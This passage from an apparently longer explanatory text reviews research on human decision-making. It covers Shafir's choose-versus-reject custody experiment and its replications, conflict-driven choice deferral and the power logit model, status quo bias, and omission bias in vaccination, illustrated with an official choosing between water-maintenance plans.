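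Slovic describes an industrial case in which the drawbacks of the decisions were easier to see. More than 12,000 firms adopted the "Zero Defects" program to persuade employees to do every job right the first time. Quality rose, but many firms found that productivity fell and they missed deadlines, and a high percentage dropped the program. These firms had apparently accepted an argument for quality without asking how much output they would give up for it. But here too, nobody had measured the managers' values beforehand.

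### Is choice or matching the better guide to what people value?

Choosing is more familiar than matching. In the first ski-trip experiment, students rated their confidence at 63 out of 100 for choosing and 43 for matching, and they found choosing more realistic. But choosing had its own bias, because students exaggerated the difference between an attribute's worst and middle levels, by 39% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Matching showed no significant bias of this kind. Someone choosing between plans could therefore penalize a plan for one bad figure more than they intend.

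Matching makes people state how much of one goal they would give up for another, which is useful when a decision has to balance the two. But many people cannot or will not do this, as the excluded answers in Sweden show, and those who do may give answers too close to the number they were shown.

A sensible response is to use each task to check the other. Choosing Plan B over Plan A implies treating a shutdown as a loss of at least 150 million. An official who finds that figure absurd has a reason to go back to Plan A. Another official might find it about right and conclude that the estimate of 50 million was too low, because it covers only repairs and lost revenue, and a shutdown would also cut off a hospital.

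## Does it matter whether people are asked to choose an option or to reject one?

Choosing and matching are different tasks, but choosing one of two options and rejecting the other seem to be the same task. If an official must end up with either Plan A or Plan B, rejecting B has the same result as approving A. On the value-based account, the official should end up with the same plan whether asked to approve one or reject one.

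### The custody problem

In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), Shafir asked 170 people to imagine serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce. They read five facts about each parent.

| Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|
| Average income | Above-average income |
| Average health | Minor health problems |
| Average working hours | Lots of work-related travel |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | Very close relationship with the child |
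| Relatively stable social life | Extremely active social life |

One group said which parent they would award sole custody to. The other group said which parent they would deny it to.

| Parent | Awarded custody | Denied custody | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 45% | 81% |
| B | 64% | 55% | 119% |

If the wording made no difference, each row would add up to 100%. The 36% who awarded custody to Parent A would have denied it to Parent B, so about 36% of the second group should have denied B custody, but 55% did. With about 85 people in each group, a sum of 119% would rarely arise by chance. But 55% is too close to half to show that most people would deny custody to Parent B.

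Shafir called Parent B the "enriched" option because B has stronger merits and stronger faults than Parent A, which give jurors reasons both to award B custody and to deny it. His explanation, the compatibility hypothesis, is that merits count for more when people choose and faults count for more when they reject. Suppose a juror scores Parent B's merits at 6 and faults at 5, and scores Parent A at 0 because everything about A is ordinary and gives no reason for either decision. If choosing multiplies merits by 1.2 and faults by 0.8, B gets 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, which is above A's 0, and wins custody. If rejecting swaps the two multipliers, B gets 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, which is below A's 0, and loses custody.

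Shafir found the same pattern in seven other problems, involving vacations, college courses, lotteries, ice cream and candidates in an election. In the two-option problems, the percentage of people who chose the enriched option plus the percentage who rejected it ranged from 110% to 125%. Usually, though, the enriched option did not get a majority in both tasks. For example, 75% chose the enriched course and 35% rejected it, so most people preferred that course in either task, but by a smaller margin when rejecting.

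### Two replications with the original materials

Klein and colleagues (2018) included the custody problem in *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 published findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. Among the 7,901 participants, 45.5% of those asked to award custody chose Parent B, as did 47.6% of those asked to deny it. These figures sum to 93%, a small effect in the opposite direction to the original. The project found significant effects in the original direction for 15 of the 28 findings, so its methods could detect such effects.

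Shafir objected that the project had tested only one of the eight problems, that the traits might have changed in meaning since 1993, and that the parents always appeared in the same order. The fixed order may explain why the effect reversed. If Parent A always came first, a slight tendency to pick the first option would have raised A's share of both choices and rejections.

Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight problems to 1,026 online workers in the United States, keeping Shafir's wording but varying the order of the options. The custody sum was 102%, almost exactly what the value-based account predicts.

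Two problems produced effects similar to Shafir's, two produced opposite effects, and four produced no reliable effect. The average standardized effect was −0.01, with a plausible range of −0.06 to 0.03, compared with an average of 0.32 in Shafir's results.

The table shows the seven problems with two options. The last column averages the share who chose the enriched option and the share who kept it by rejecting the other one.

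| Problem | Sum for the enriched option, 1993 | Sum for the enriched option, 2021 | Average share preferring it, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 102% | 53% |
| Vacation | 115% | 96% | 47% |
| College course | 110% | 95% | 57% |
| First pair of lotteries | 125% | 113% | 75% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 117% | 119% | 76% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% | 55% |
| Election candidate | 113% | 80% | 19% |

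### Does choosing magnify every difference?

The 2021 sums were far from 100% only when one option was a clear favorite. The accentuation hypothesis, which the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997, predicts this pattern. He suggested that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. The better option should therefore win by a larger margin when people choose than when they reject, whether or not it is the one with strong merits and faults.

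When the enriched option is also the more attractive one, both theories predict that the percentages choosing and rejecting it will sum to more than 100%. To tell the theories apart, researchers need an enriched option that most people dislike, such as one candidate in the election problem. On the compatibility hypothesis, the candidate's merits should count for more when people say whom they would vote for, and the faults should count for more when they say whom they would not vote for, so the sum should still be above 100%. On the accentuation hypothesis, the candidate's overall inferiority should count for more when people choose than when they reject. Few people would then choose the candidate, somewhat more would keep the candidate when asked to reject one, and the sum should be below 100%.

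In Shafir's 1993 election problem, 21% chose the enriched candidate and 92% rejected that candidate, totaling 113%, as compatibility predicts. In 2021, 9% chose and 71% rejected this candidate, totaling 80%, as accentuation predicts. In *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, Ganzach (2025) argues that both theories explain Shafir's original results equally well because the enriched options were the more attractive ones. This is true of the other two-option problems, but the 1993 election result fits only compatibility. However, the 2021 sample was more than twice as large, and a statistical test across all seven problems also supported accentuation.

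In 1995, Ganzach obtained results opposite to Shafir's, using enriched options that were less attractive than their alternatives. He thinks several later studies also support accentuation, but concedes that his own study was not designed to decide between the theories. He calls for a preregistered experiment with unattractive enriched options.

Chen and Proctor (2017), in *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect*, proposed that rejecting is harder than choosing and leaves people less able to tell the options apart, which could explain the pattern without any role for justification. Ganzach shows that this alone would push the favorite's sum above 100%. Suppose 80% of people prefer X, and everyone answers correctly when choosing. When rejecting, 20% should name X. If one person in ten gets the question backward and names the option they want to keep, the share rejecting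 X rises to 26%, and X's sum is 106%. When people are evenly divided, the errors cancel out and the sum stays at 100%.

The 2021 figures fit this account surprisingly well. If one in four participants had answered the rejection question backward, the predicted share rejecting the enriched option would be within about three percentage points of the actual share in every problem except the college course, one of the seven. But this error rate was chosen to fit the results, and it is very high, equivalent to half the participants guessing. Carelessness is also not an obvious cause, because Chandrashekar and colleagues found that excluding people who failed attention checks or said they had not taken the study seriously made no difference.

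### Had the traits changed?

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, agreed that the original custody problem no longer works, having failed to reproduce the 1993 result themselves in 2021. They attributed the failure to the parents' traits rather than to the theory. In new surveys, people rated each trait from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). All five of Parent A's supposedly neutral traits scored above 1, and three scored above 2. Of Parent B's supposed faults, minor health problems scored a nearly neutral −0.19. Parent A therefore now had merits, and Parent B had few serious faults.

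They then wrote two new versions. In the first, Parent A was not great at telling jokes and had mild dietary restrictions, among other near-neutral traits. Parent B had a fairly close relationship with the child, a good income and light working hours, but drank almost every night and was lax about household rules. The second version changed only Parent A and kept all five of Parent B's original traits.

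| Version | Participants | Awarded custody to Parent B | Denied custody to Parent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Second | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

These sums are at least as large as the original one, and far too large to be due to chance. The first version is also hard to explain by accentuation or errors. If rejecting only makes people less sensitive to the gap between the parents, Parent B's lead should shrink, at most to nothing, so no more than half should deny B custody. But 57% did, and a share that far above half would arise by chance only about one time in 50. Compatibility explains it easily. Ganzach does not take this result into account in claiming that no study of this design favors compatibility over accentuation.

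In a 2025 reply, the replication team pointed out that Shafir and Cheek had repaired only one of the eight problems, and that the cutoffs for classifying traits as neutral or strong were not preregistered. No one could verify that the traits had changed, because Shafir's original ratings no longer exist. The 1993 article reported only a simpler check, in which at least 85% of 26 people agreed that the enriched option had more reasons both for and against it. The team also noted that many old experiments still work with their original materials, including one by Shafir and others about prices and inflation.

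### When is a direct replication a fair test?

A direct replication shows whether the original materials still produce the original result, but it tests the theory only if the materials still have the properties the theory requires. Shafir and Cheek give the example of a 1999 study in which 61% of Americans judged Ronald Reagan more confident than the British prime minister John Major, and 71% judged him more insecure. The explanation was that Americans knew more about Reagan and so could find more evidence for either description. Repeating the study with students who have barely heard of either man would not test that explanation.

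Klein and colleagues applied this principle in some of their other studies. They updated the prices and products in one shopping problem and adjusted another for inflation, and both effects appeared again. They left the custody traits unchanged, but it would be unreasonable to blame them for this, because the 1993 article included no instruction to change them and nobody had described a screening step.

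Appealing to changed circumstances is risky because it can excuse any failed replication. In *Many Labs 2*, results varied more between effects than between samples or settings, which is a reason not to blame the setting by default. But the project compared places at roughly the same time, so it provides little evidence about changes over 30 years. Changing attitudes also cannot easily explain why Chandrashekar and colleagues got the opposite result in Shafir's eighth problem, which involved three lotteries. Ganzach suggests that the extra lottery made rejecting harder, but that explanation came after the result.

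The best safeguard is to set criteria for the materials in advance and have a separate group rate them before the experiment. If materials that meet the criteria still produce no effect, that counts against the theory. Researchers have not yet done this for Shafir's other problems. Research on choice deferral needs the same care, because some well-known studies there have also failed to replicate.

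### Approving one plan or vetoing another

FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failures and one mixed outcome, which is a fair count. Shafir's claim that enriched options generally attract both extra choices and extra rejections does not hold for his original materials, but it does for one carefully rebuilt problem, which independent researchers should now repeat. There is broader evidence that a clear favorite wins by less when people reject than when they choose, though it is unclear whether the cause is a need for justification or difficulty with the task.

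These experiments involved students and online participants, so applying them to an official who approves or vetoes plans is inference. At the water authority, Plan A is the enriched option because it has both the larger benefit and the risk of a shutdown. If compatibility operates, asking "Which plan do you approve?" draws attention to Plan A's 9 million, while asking "Which plan do you veto?" draws attention to the shutdown. The veto question would then make the official less likely to end up with Plan A, the best option.

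If accentuation operates, an official asked for a veto should be less likely to end up with whichever plan they already prefer. This should again hurt Plan A among officials who lean toward it, but help it among those who lean toward Plan B. Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration*, offer another reason why officials who lean toward Plan B could end up with Plan A. They found that rejecting can make people think more about an option they would normally pass over, which helps that option if its features are appealing and may hurt it if they are not. An official who leans toward Plan B might therefore look again at Plan A and notice the extra 3 million, or might dwell on the shutdown.

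A real veto can also differ from the one in these experiments, where participants had to keep one option. An official who can veto both plans may end up with the current schedule, which is worse than either. The wording may affect confidence too. In *Rejecting a bad option feels like choosing a good one*, a set of studies with 4,151 participants, people felt surer of their decisions when they chose between good options or rejected one of two bad ones. An official who vetoes the worse of two poor plans may therefore feel more certain than one who approves the better, without having better grounds for the decision.

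## Do people put off deciding when the options are hard to compare?

In 1992 two psychologists argued that people are more likely to defer a choice when the options are hard to compare. For example, an official who is not confident enough to choose between two plans may ask to see both again next month. The idea became one of the best-known claims about reason-based choice, but a large set of replications has since cast doubt on the experiments behind it.

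### One bargain or two

In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) proposed that people are more likely to wait or look for other options when conflict is high. In one of their problems, some people could buy a cheap, popular Sony CD player or wait, while others could also buy a more expensive, more sophisticated Aiwa. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) gives the results.

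| Decision | Sony only | Sony and Aiwa |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the Sony | 66% | 27% |
| Buy the Aiwa | not offered | 27% |
| Wait | 34% | 46% |

As expected, the Aiwa took some of the Sony's buyers, but surprisingly, more people also chose to wait. Anyone who prefers waiting to both players should also prefer it to the Sony alone, so at least 46% of the first group should have waited, but only 34% did. This violates the regularity condition.

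A defender of the value-based account could reply that the Aiwa was informative, since two good deals in one shop might suggest that good deals are common and that it is worth looking further. Shafir describes an experiment with real money that makes this reply harder to defend. Participants read a list of 12 gambles, and then each was offered two of them. One was always a 65% chance of winning $15. For half the participants, the other was a 30% chance of $35, which had a bigger prize but worse odds. For the rest, it was a 65% chance of $14, which was plainly worse. Participants could pay $1 to add a third gamble drawn at random from the list.

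Participants paid for another gamble 64% of the time when the choice was hard and 40% of the time when it was easy. They had all read the same list, so they could learn little from their pair about what else was available. Both pairs included the $15 gamble, so people facing the hard choice had at least as good an option as people facing the easy one and no more reason to keep looking.

In a third experiment, 80 students had earned $1.50 and could exchange it for a metal pen that cost just over $2. Of the students offered only this pen, 25% kept the money. Of those also offered a pair of plastic pens of about the same price as an alternative, 53% kept the money. With about 40 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points.

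### Equally attractive products

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, proposed that a second good option makes people wait when it seems about as attractive overall as the first, because they can't tell which one they prefer. In his account, the number and size of the differences between the options hardly matter. Another possible explanation is that people dislike giving something up, in which case they should wait more when the options differ in more ways or by larger amounts.

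In one of Dhar's experiments, 300 students looked at five products on sale at a chain of stores. They then imagined that the first store they visited had only one or two of the five. They could buy there or go to another store. The table averages the results for cordless phones, headphones, laptops and cameras.

| Products in the first store | Share who did not buy |
|---|---|
| One attractive product | 36% |
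| Two equally attractive products | 47% |
| One attractive product and one inferior product | 18% |

It made no significant difference whether the two attractive products differed by a little or a lot or, in another experiment, whether they differed on two features or four.

The last row of the table is the hardest to explain with the value-based account. Few students wanted the inferior product, yet adding it halved the share who left without buying. This resembles the attraction effect, except that the decoy draws people away from waiting rather than from a competing product.

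Dhar also asked 30 students to think aloud. When the two products were equally attractive, students deferred 44% of the time. Those who deferred voiced an average of 2.6 favorable thoughts about one product and 2.4 about the other, while those who bought something voiced 2.6 about the product they chose and 1.4 about the other.

Going through the features one by one seems to have increased deferral. In a study of 190 students, those who first rated how each feature affected their preference deferred 17 percentage points more often and rated the two products as closer in attractiveness. When students first practiced putting money values on the differences between products, how close the products were had less influence on whether they deferred. This practice, which is similar to a matching task, may help because it produces a rate of exchange, whereas a list of pros and cons can leave people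 with good arguments on both sides.

In 1998 Mary Frances Luce reported that people were also more likely to defer a decision when the tradeoff was emotionally difficult. For instance, a car buyer may find it more painful to accept less safety for a lower price than to accept less comfort.

### Forty replications

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) revisited all of these findings in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reexamining published data and running 40 new studies with 26,703 participants. Some of the studies were direct replications, and others tested the same ideas with different materials. Between them, the studies compared two attractive options with one, a tradeoff with a choice in which one option is plainly better, and a difficult tradeoff with an easy one.

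The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be replicated. Evangelidis and colleagues concluded that more research is needed to reveal a robust link between deferral and the conflict that experimenters create. One of those colleagues, Simonson, had helped develop the theory as a co-author of *Reason-based choice*.

Small samples are unlikely to explain these results. The 40 studies had an average of 668 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups would have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 46%, the difference in the CD-player problem. A few studies might miss a real effect of that size, but most of those that tested it should have found it.

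Conflict may influence some people without increasing deferral overall, so the replications do not prove that it has no effect. A second attractive option makes a choice harder, but it also gives people another chance to find something they want. If 10% of shoppers start waiting because they can't decide and another 10% stop waiting because they like the new product, the total number waiting doesn't change.

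This explanation has drawbacks, however. Tversky and Shafir claimed that conflict could outweigh the appeal of an extra option, and the value-based account can easily explain results in which it doesn't. The explanation also works poorly for Luce's comparison, where people have the same number of options whether the tradeoff is difficult or easy. Given the current evidence, it is reasonable to believe that some people put off some hard choices, but not that offering two good options instead of one will generally make people wait.

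### Physicians with two drugs to choose from

Perhaps students and online shoppers don't care enough about imaginary purchases to feel much conflict. Physicians have more experience of difficult choices. In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) found a large effect in a mail survey that asked 287 family physicians in Ontario about a patient with osteoarthritis. When only one new medication was available, 72% prescribed it, but when there were two to choose from, only 53% prescribed either. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of deciding between the drugs had led some physicians to start neither.

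Redelmeier and Shafir also asked neurologists and neurosurgeons which patient should have surgery on a neck artery first. When the choice was between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38% chose the man. When the choice also included a second woman very similar to the first, 58% chose him. Nobody could defer the decision, but adding the second woman made the man the one patient who stood out. Redelmeier and Shafir, quoted by the Stanford University News Service, described the psychological factors as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", since physicians can consult colleagues, patients and the medical literature.

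Later tests with physicians have not supported the main result. Roswarski's *Human decision-making in medicine* repeated the osteoarthritis scenario in a survey of 190 physicians. They were as likely to prescribe a new medication when offered two as when offered one.

A 2025 randomized trial by Altinger and colleagues, described by Collins in *More options, more action*, found an effect in the opposite direction. The trial studied computer alerts that show primary care physicians alternative care options. Physicians were more likely to choose an alternative when the alert listed several appropriate ones than when it listed one.

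The trial is strong evidence against showing physicians only one suggestion at a time, a practice that people might infer from the 1995 survey. These physicians may still have felt conflict, but a longer list is also more likely to include something that suits the patient, which could have offset its effect. Of the three studies, only the oldest found that offering an extra treatment led to less treatment.

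### Other reasons for deferring

A simpler explanation for much deferral is that people don't like any of the options enough, which gives them a good reason to wait. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) reviews research in which people deferred more when the options were less attractive, even if the gap between them stayed the same. Su (2023) found that the average value of the options was the strongest predictor of deferral, although people also deferred more when the options were similar to one another. That study was small and its participants varied a great deal, with 28 of the 45 deferring in less than about 20% of their choices.

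Bhatia and Mullett also discuss Dhar and Steven Sherman's finding that people deferred more when two options had the same good features and different bad ones than when the options had the same bad features and different good ones. If people ignore what the options share, they compare only faults in the first case and only merits in the second. An official might therefore hesitate more over two plans with equal savings and different dangers than over two plans with the same danger and different savings. The result calls for some caution because it comes from the same tradition of consumer experiments as the findings that Evangelidis and colleagues questioned.

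*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted, but it disappeared when one option was clearly better than the other. Krijnen and colleagues suggest that people follow a rule that important decisions should take more time. The rule is often sensible, but it can lead people to delay when they have nothing left to find out.

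In Bhatia and Mullett's model of deferral, people gather evidence for each option and choose once the evidence for one is strong enough. If that hasn't happened by some time limit, they defer. Closely matched options lead to deferral because the evidence is slow to favor one over the other, and poor options do so because the evidence for them builds up slowly. An experiment confirmed the model's predictions about how deferral relates to decision time.

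Under this model, time pressure could increase deferral by making people give up sooner, or reduce it by making them settle for weaker evidence. An official with ten minutes per plan might send more plans back, or might approve more of them on a quick impression.

### Does a bigger tradeoff create more conflict?

The usual assumption is that larger differences make a choice harder, since the chooser has to give up more. Scholten and Sherman (2006), in *Tradeoffs and Theory*, point out that many people have the opposite intuition. Suppose one phone offers half an hour more talk time than another but weighs 15 grams more. Neither difference gives the buyer much reason to choose one phone over the other. If the differences are three hours and 90 grams, the buyer has a strong reason for either choice, but also gives up more.

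Scholten and Sherman combined these ideas in a model where conflict comes from concern about what one must sacrifice and concern about whether one has a good argument. As a tradeoff grows, the first concern increases and the second decreases. The model generally predicts that conflict will rise at first and then fall, and two experiments supported this. The second experiment also tested whether people who worry more about having a good argument find large tradeoffs easier relative to small ones, as the model predicts, and the results were consistent with that.

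If conflict rises and then falls as tradeoffs get larger, a small tradeoff and a large one can produce equal conflict, which might explain why the size of the differences had no effect in Dhar's experiments. However, Dhar's own explanation is simpler. Scholten and Sherman also studied conflict rather than deferral, and people can find a choice painful without putting it off.

At the water authority, Plan A earns 3 million more than Plan B but adds a 2% chance of a shutdown. If Plan A earned only 1.1 million more, it would still be slightly better on average, but the small gain would be a weak justification after a shutdown. If the benefit and the risk were both larger, the official would have stronger reasons to choose either plan and more to regret about either choice.

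### A formula for hesitation

Economists often predict choices with a logit model, in which an option's chance of being chosen depends on its share of the total value on offer. Standard versions give "choose nothing" a fixed value, as if it were one more product. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, lets that value change with the options:

Chance of choosing option a from menu M = u(a) ÷ [sum of u for every option in M + D(M)]

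A menu M is the set of options on offer. Option a has value u(a), which is the same in every menu. D(M) is the value of deferring when the menu is M, and people are more likely to defer when D(M) is larger.

This formula can fit almost any pattern of deferral, because D(M) can take a different value for every menu. Gerasimou therefore concentrates on a stricter version, the power logit, which calculates D(M) from the options themselves:

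Chance of choosing option a from menu M = [v(a) ÷ sum of v for every option in M]^p

Here v(a) measures how strongly option a appeals to the chooser, and p measures hesitation. If p is 1, the chooser never defers. If p is 2, the chooser behaves like someone who looks at the menu twice, picks an option only if it ranks first both times, and otherwise defers. Gerasimou gives the example of a person who reviews insurance plans in the morning and again in the evening.

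The table applies the formula with p = 2 to two menus whose values add up to 10.

| Menu | Chance of choosing the first option | Chance of choosing the second option | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of 5 and 5 | (5 ÷ 10)² = 25% | (5 ÷ 10)² = 25% | 50% |
| Values of 8 and 2 | (8 ÷ 10)² = 64% | (2 ÷ 10)² = 4% | 32% |

To convert these results to the general formula, let u be the square of v. In the first menu, u is 25 for both options and D is 50. In the second, u is 64 for one option and 4 for the other, and D is 32. The total of v is the same in both menus, but people defer less in the second, where one option clearly leads.

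Adding an option can make deferral more or less likely. Adding a third option worth 5 to the first menu would raise the chance of deferring to 67%, because the same option is less likely to win twice when three are equal. Adding one worth 40 instead would lower the chance to 34%. Gerasimou calls this the "roller-coaster" effect and uses it to explain why larger menus sometimes overwhelm people and sometimes don't.

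The power logit leaves out some ordinary reasons for deferral. With only one option, the formula predicts that nobody will defer, but 34% of people did not buy the Sony when it was the only player on offer. Multiplying every value by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the formula can't explain why people defer more when all the options are poor. Gerasimou intends it for cases where each option is good enough but the options are hard to compare. The power logit often fitted data from Bhatia and Mullett's experiment on choosing films better than models that gave deferral a fixed or random value.

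The formula predicts that people will defer more often when they have two good options instead of one, one of the effects that Evangelidis and colleagues questioned. It clearly describes how conflict could cause deferral, but it can't show that conflict usually does.

### Are choices more consistent when people can wait?

Most experiments on choice make people pick something, which may produce contradictory answers if some people can't compare the options. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, using two experiments with five real headsets.

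Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now." At the end, the computer picked one menu for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 of their payment in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who had chosen a headset and then changed their minds lost £4 or £6.

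About 35% of the participants who were allowed to defer did so at least once. Those who deferred did so at roughly 12 menus on average, nearly half of the total. In the first experiment they may have been waiting for information, because they could try the headsets before the final choice. But people deferred about as often in the second experiment, where they couldn't try them first.

The researchers counted participants as consistent if they never contradicted themselves, for instance by choosing headset X when Y was available and then Y when X was available. In the two experiments combined, 57% of people who had to choose were consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer.

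But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus and subtracted the share who were consistent by luck. The corrected scores were 57% and 63%, a gap less than half the original size.

The first experiment also calls for caution because the researchers excluded 58 people who had deferred when a menu contained only one headset, where waiting could only cost them money. The other group could not defer, so nobody in it could make this mistake. If the people who made it were careless, excluding them made the group that could defer look more consistent. The second experiment had no menus with one headset, and the gap was again 14 percentage points, but that experiment was too small to rule out chance on its own.

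The difference was clearest among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 46% were consistent when they had to choose and 76% when they could defer. In the most decisive third, the figures were 69% and 71%. Waiting therefore seems to help mainly people who find choices hard. However, people can be consistent and still choose badly, since someone can consistently prefer the worse headset.

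### When is it reasonable to wait?

Deferral is reasonable when the expected benefit of waiting is greater than the loss from waiting. In the second headset experiment, for example, a winner who deferred lost 50p, while one who later switched lost £6. Deferring could save money only for someone who thought they had at least a one-in-12 chance of changing their mind. Someone who was sure of their choice, or happy to stick with either headset, had no reason to pay the 50p.

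The same reasoning applies to the water authority. Suppose the 2% chance of a shutdown under Plan A is an average of two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the equipment is in good condition and the true risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is worn and the true risk is 11%. An inspection would show whether the equipment is worn.

Without the inspection, the official should approve Plan A, which is worth 8 million on average. The inspection would let the official approve Plan A if the equipment is good, for an expected 8.5 million, and switch to Plan B if it is worn, for 6 million. This raises the average to 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.25 million, so the inspection is worth 250,000. The official should wait for it if the delay and the inspection together cost less than that.

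An inspection does not help with this decision if no possible result would change it. Plan A is better than Plan B as long as the risk is below 6%. If the inspection could only show a risk between 1% and 4%, the official would approve Plan A whatever the result, so waiting for it would be a mistake.

An inspection also can't help if the official is unsure how much an interruption of the water supply matters compared with money. Delaying the decision might help, but only if the official uses the time to work out how much money avoiding an interruption is worth, or to ask the people who would lose their water.

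Sometimes two plans are so close in value that it is hardly worth finding out which is better. If one is worth 6.1 million and the other 6 million, choosing the wrong one costs 100,000. A delay that costs more than that is a waste, unless new information could reveal a bigger difference between them or a better plan is likely to turn up.

The official can also ask whether they would have approved Plan A if it had been the only plan. If so, Plan B's arrival is not a reason to approve nothing, unless it reveals something new about Plan A or about what other plans might be possible. The physicians in the 1995 survey could have asked the same question about each drug.

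The loss from waiting depends on how long the wait lasts. Suppose Plan A's benefits would build up evenly over four years and end on a fixed date, so that each month of delay loses about 170,000. Waiting one month for the inspection result is worthwhile if the inspection itself is cheap, but if the result takes two months, the official should approve Plan A now.

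## Why can doing nothing feel safer than acting?

An official who waits for an inspection still intends to decide. Another official might never decide and leave the current maintenance schedule running, even though it is worth less than Plan A or Plan B. That official may be attached to the way things are (status quo bias), may think it worse to cause a shutdown by acting than to lose money by not acting (omission bias), or may expect to regret a failed plan more than a missed opportunity (anticipated regret). These motives are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same choice.

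### A plan that starts unless someone objects

The motives lead to different choices when a change will happen unless someone stops it. Suppose Plan A will begin on Monday unless the official objects. An official who is attached to the current schedule is likely to object in order to keep it. An official who dislikes causing harm by acting is likely to stay silent and let Plan A begin. Regret could favor either choice. If an expensive pump has just failed under the current schedule, the official may expect to regret blocking Plan A more than allowing it.

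*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarizes experiments that the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1992, which varied whether each option required an action and whether it kept the status quo. When keeping the status quo required an action and giving it up did not, participants favored giving it up. When both options required an action, they showed no preference for the status quo. When both options led to something new, they still preferred the one that required no action. Ritov and Baron concluded that most of what looked like attachment to the status quo was a preference for not acting.

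This conclusion was probably too strong. Maurice Schweitzer found that people also favored the status quo when every option required an action, and Baron and Ritov, in their own 1994 experiments, found some attachment to the status quo that omission bias did not explain. People seem to prefer both inaction and the status quo, and we can't tell which preference is responsible in an ordinary choice between signing and not signing.

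### How strongly does the status quo attract choices?

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, some students imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. Others imagined inheriting a portfolio already invested mostly in one of the four, and read that the taxes and fees for changing it were insignificant. Across the decisions, students tended to choose an option more often when it was the status quo.

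To show how large the effect was, Samuelson and Zeckhauser applied it to an election. If two candidates were otherwise equally popular, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. With four such candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% of the vote instead of 25%. The effect was weaker when students strongly preferred one of the options, and stronger when there were more options.

*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the decisions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. The effect appeared again for investments, job offers and a highway safety budget, but there was little sign of it in choices of a new car's color. It was strongest for the budget, where the odds of people choosing an option were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current allocation as when it was a change.

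Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car was different because a buyer can change its color just by telling the dealer. Changing jobs means moving and making new friends, even if the experimenter doesn't mention it. A current budget may also be informative, since somebody presumably had reasons for setting it. The replications show that people tend to choose an option more often when it is the status quo, but some of those choices may be sensible.

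Real decisions can also differ widely with the default, as in a study of car insurance in two American states described by Xiao and colleagues. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and only 20% bought it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways. The figures also cannot separate status quo bias from omission bias, because drivers who did nothing also kept the status quo.

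### A vaccine that carries its own risk

The best-known evidence for omission bias comes from Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). In one experiment, participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate.

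A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000 children. Most participants set their limit well below 9. Within this group, the average limit was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 leaves the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000, which means four extra deaths for every 10,000 children.

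Ritov and Baron argued that parents feel less responsible for a death from flu than for a death from a vaccine they chose. In a variation that supports this, participants were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they read that the children killed by the vaccine were the same ones who would have died of flu, so the vaccine created no new victims. In another variation, some children were at special risk from the vaccine, but no test could identify them. This made participants more reluctant, although the overall risk was the same.

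In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned this research and the idea that reluctance to vaccinate shows a general preference for inaction. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reports one of their criticisms, that balancing one small probability against another is a complicated calculation. Asking people whether they would vaccinate at a given risk would be simpler and perhaps more accurate. People may also hold firm beliefs about risking a child's life that have nothing to do with acts and omissions.

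Research on matching tasks strengthens the first criticism. Participants in the vaccination study had to fill in the vaccine risk that would just balance the risk from flu. In the ski-trip experiments, students gave 46% too much weight to the attribute they were filling in. The same distortion in the vaccination study would turn a true answer of 10 into about 7, even if participants had no preference for inaction. But it would not explain why some people accepted no risk at all, or why the reluctance shrank when the victims were the same children.

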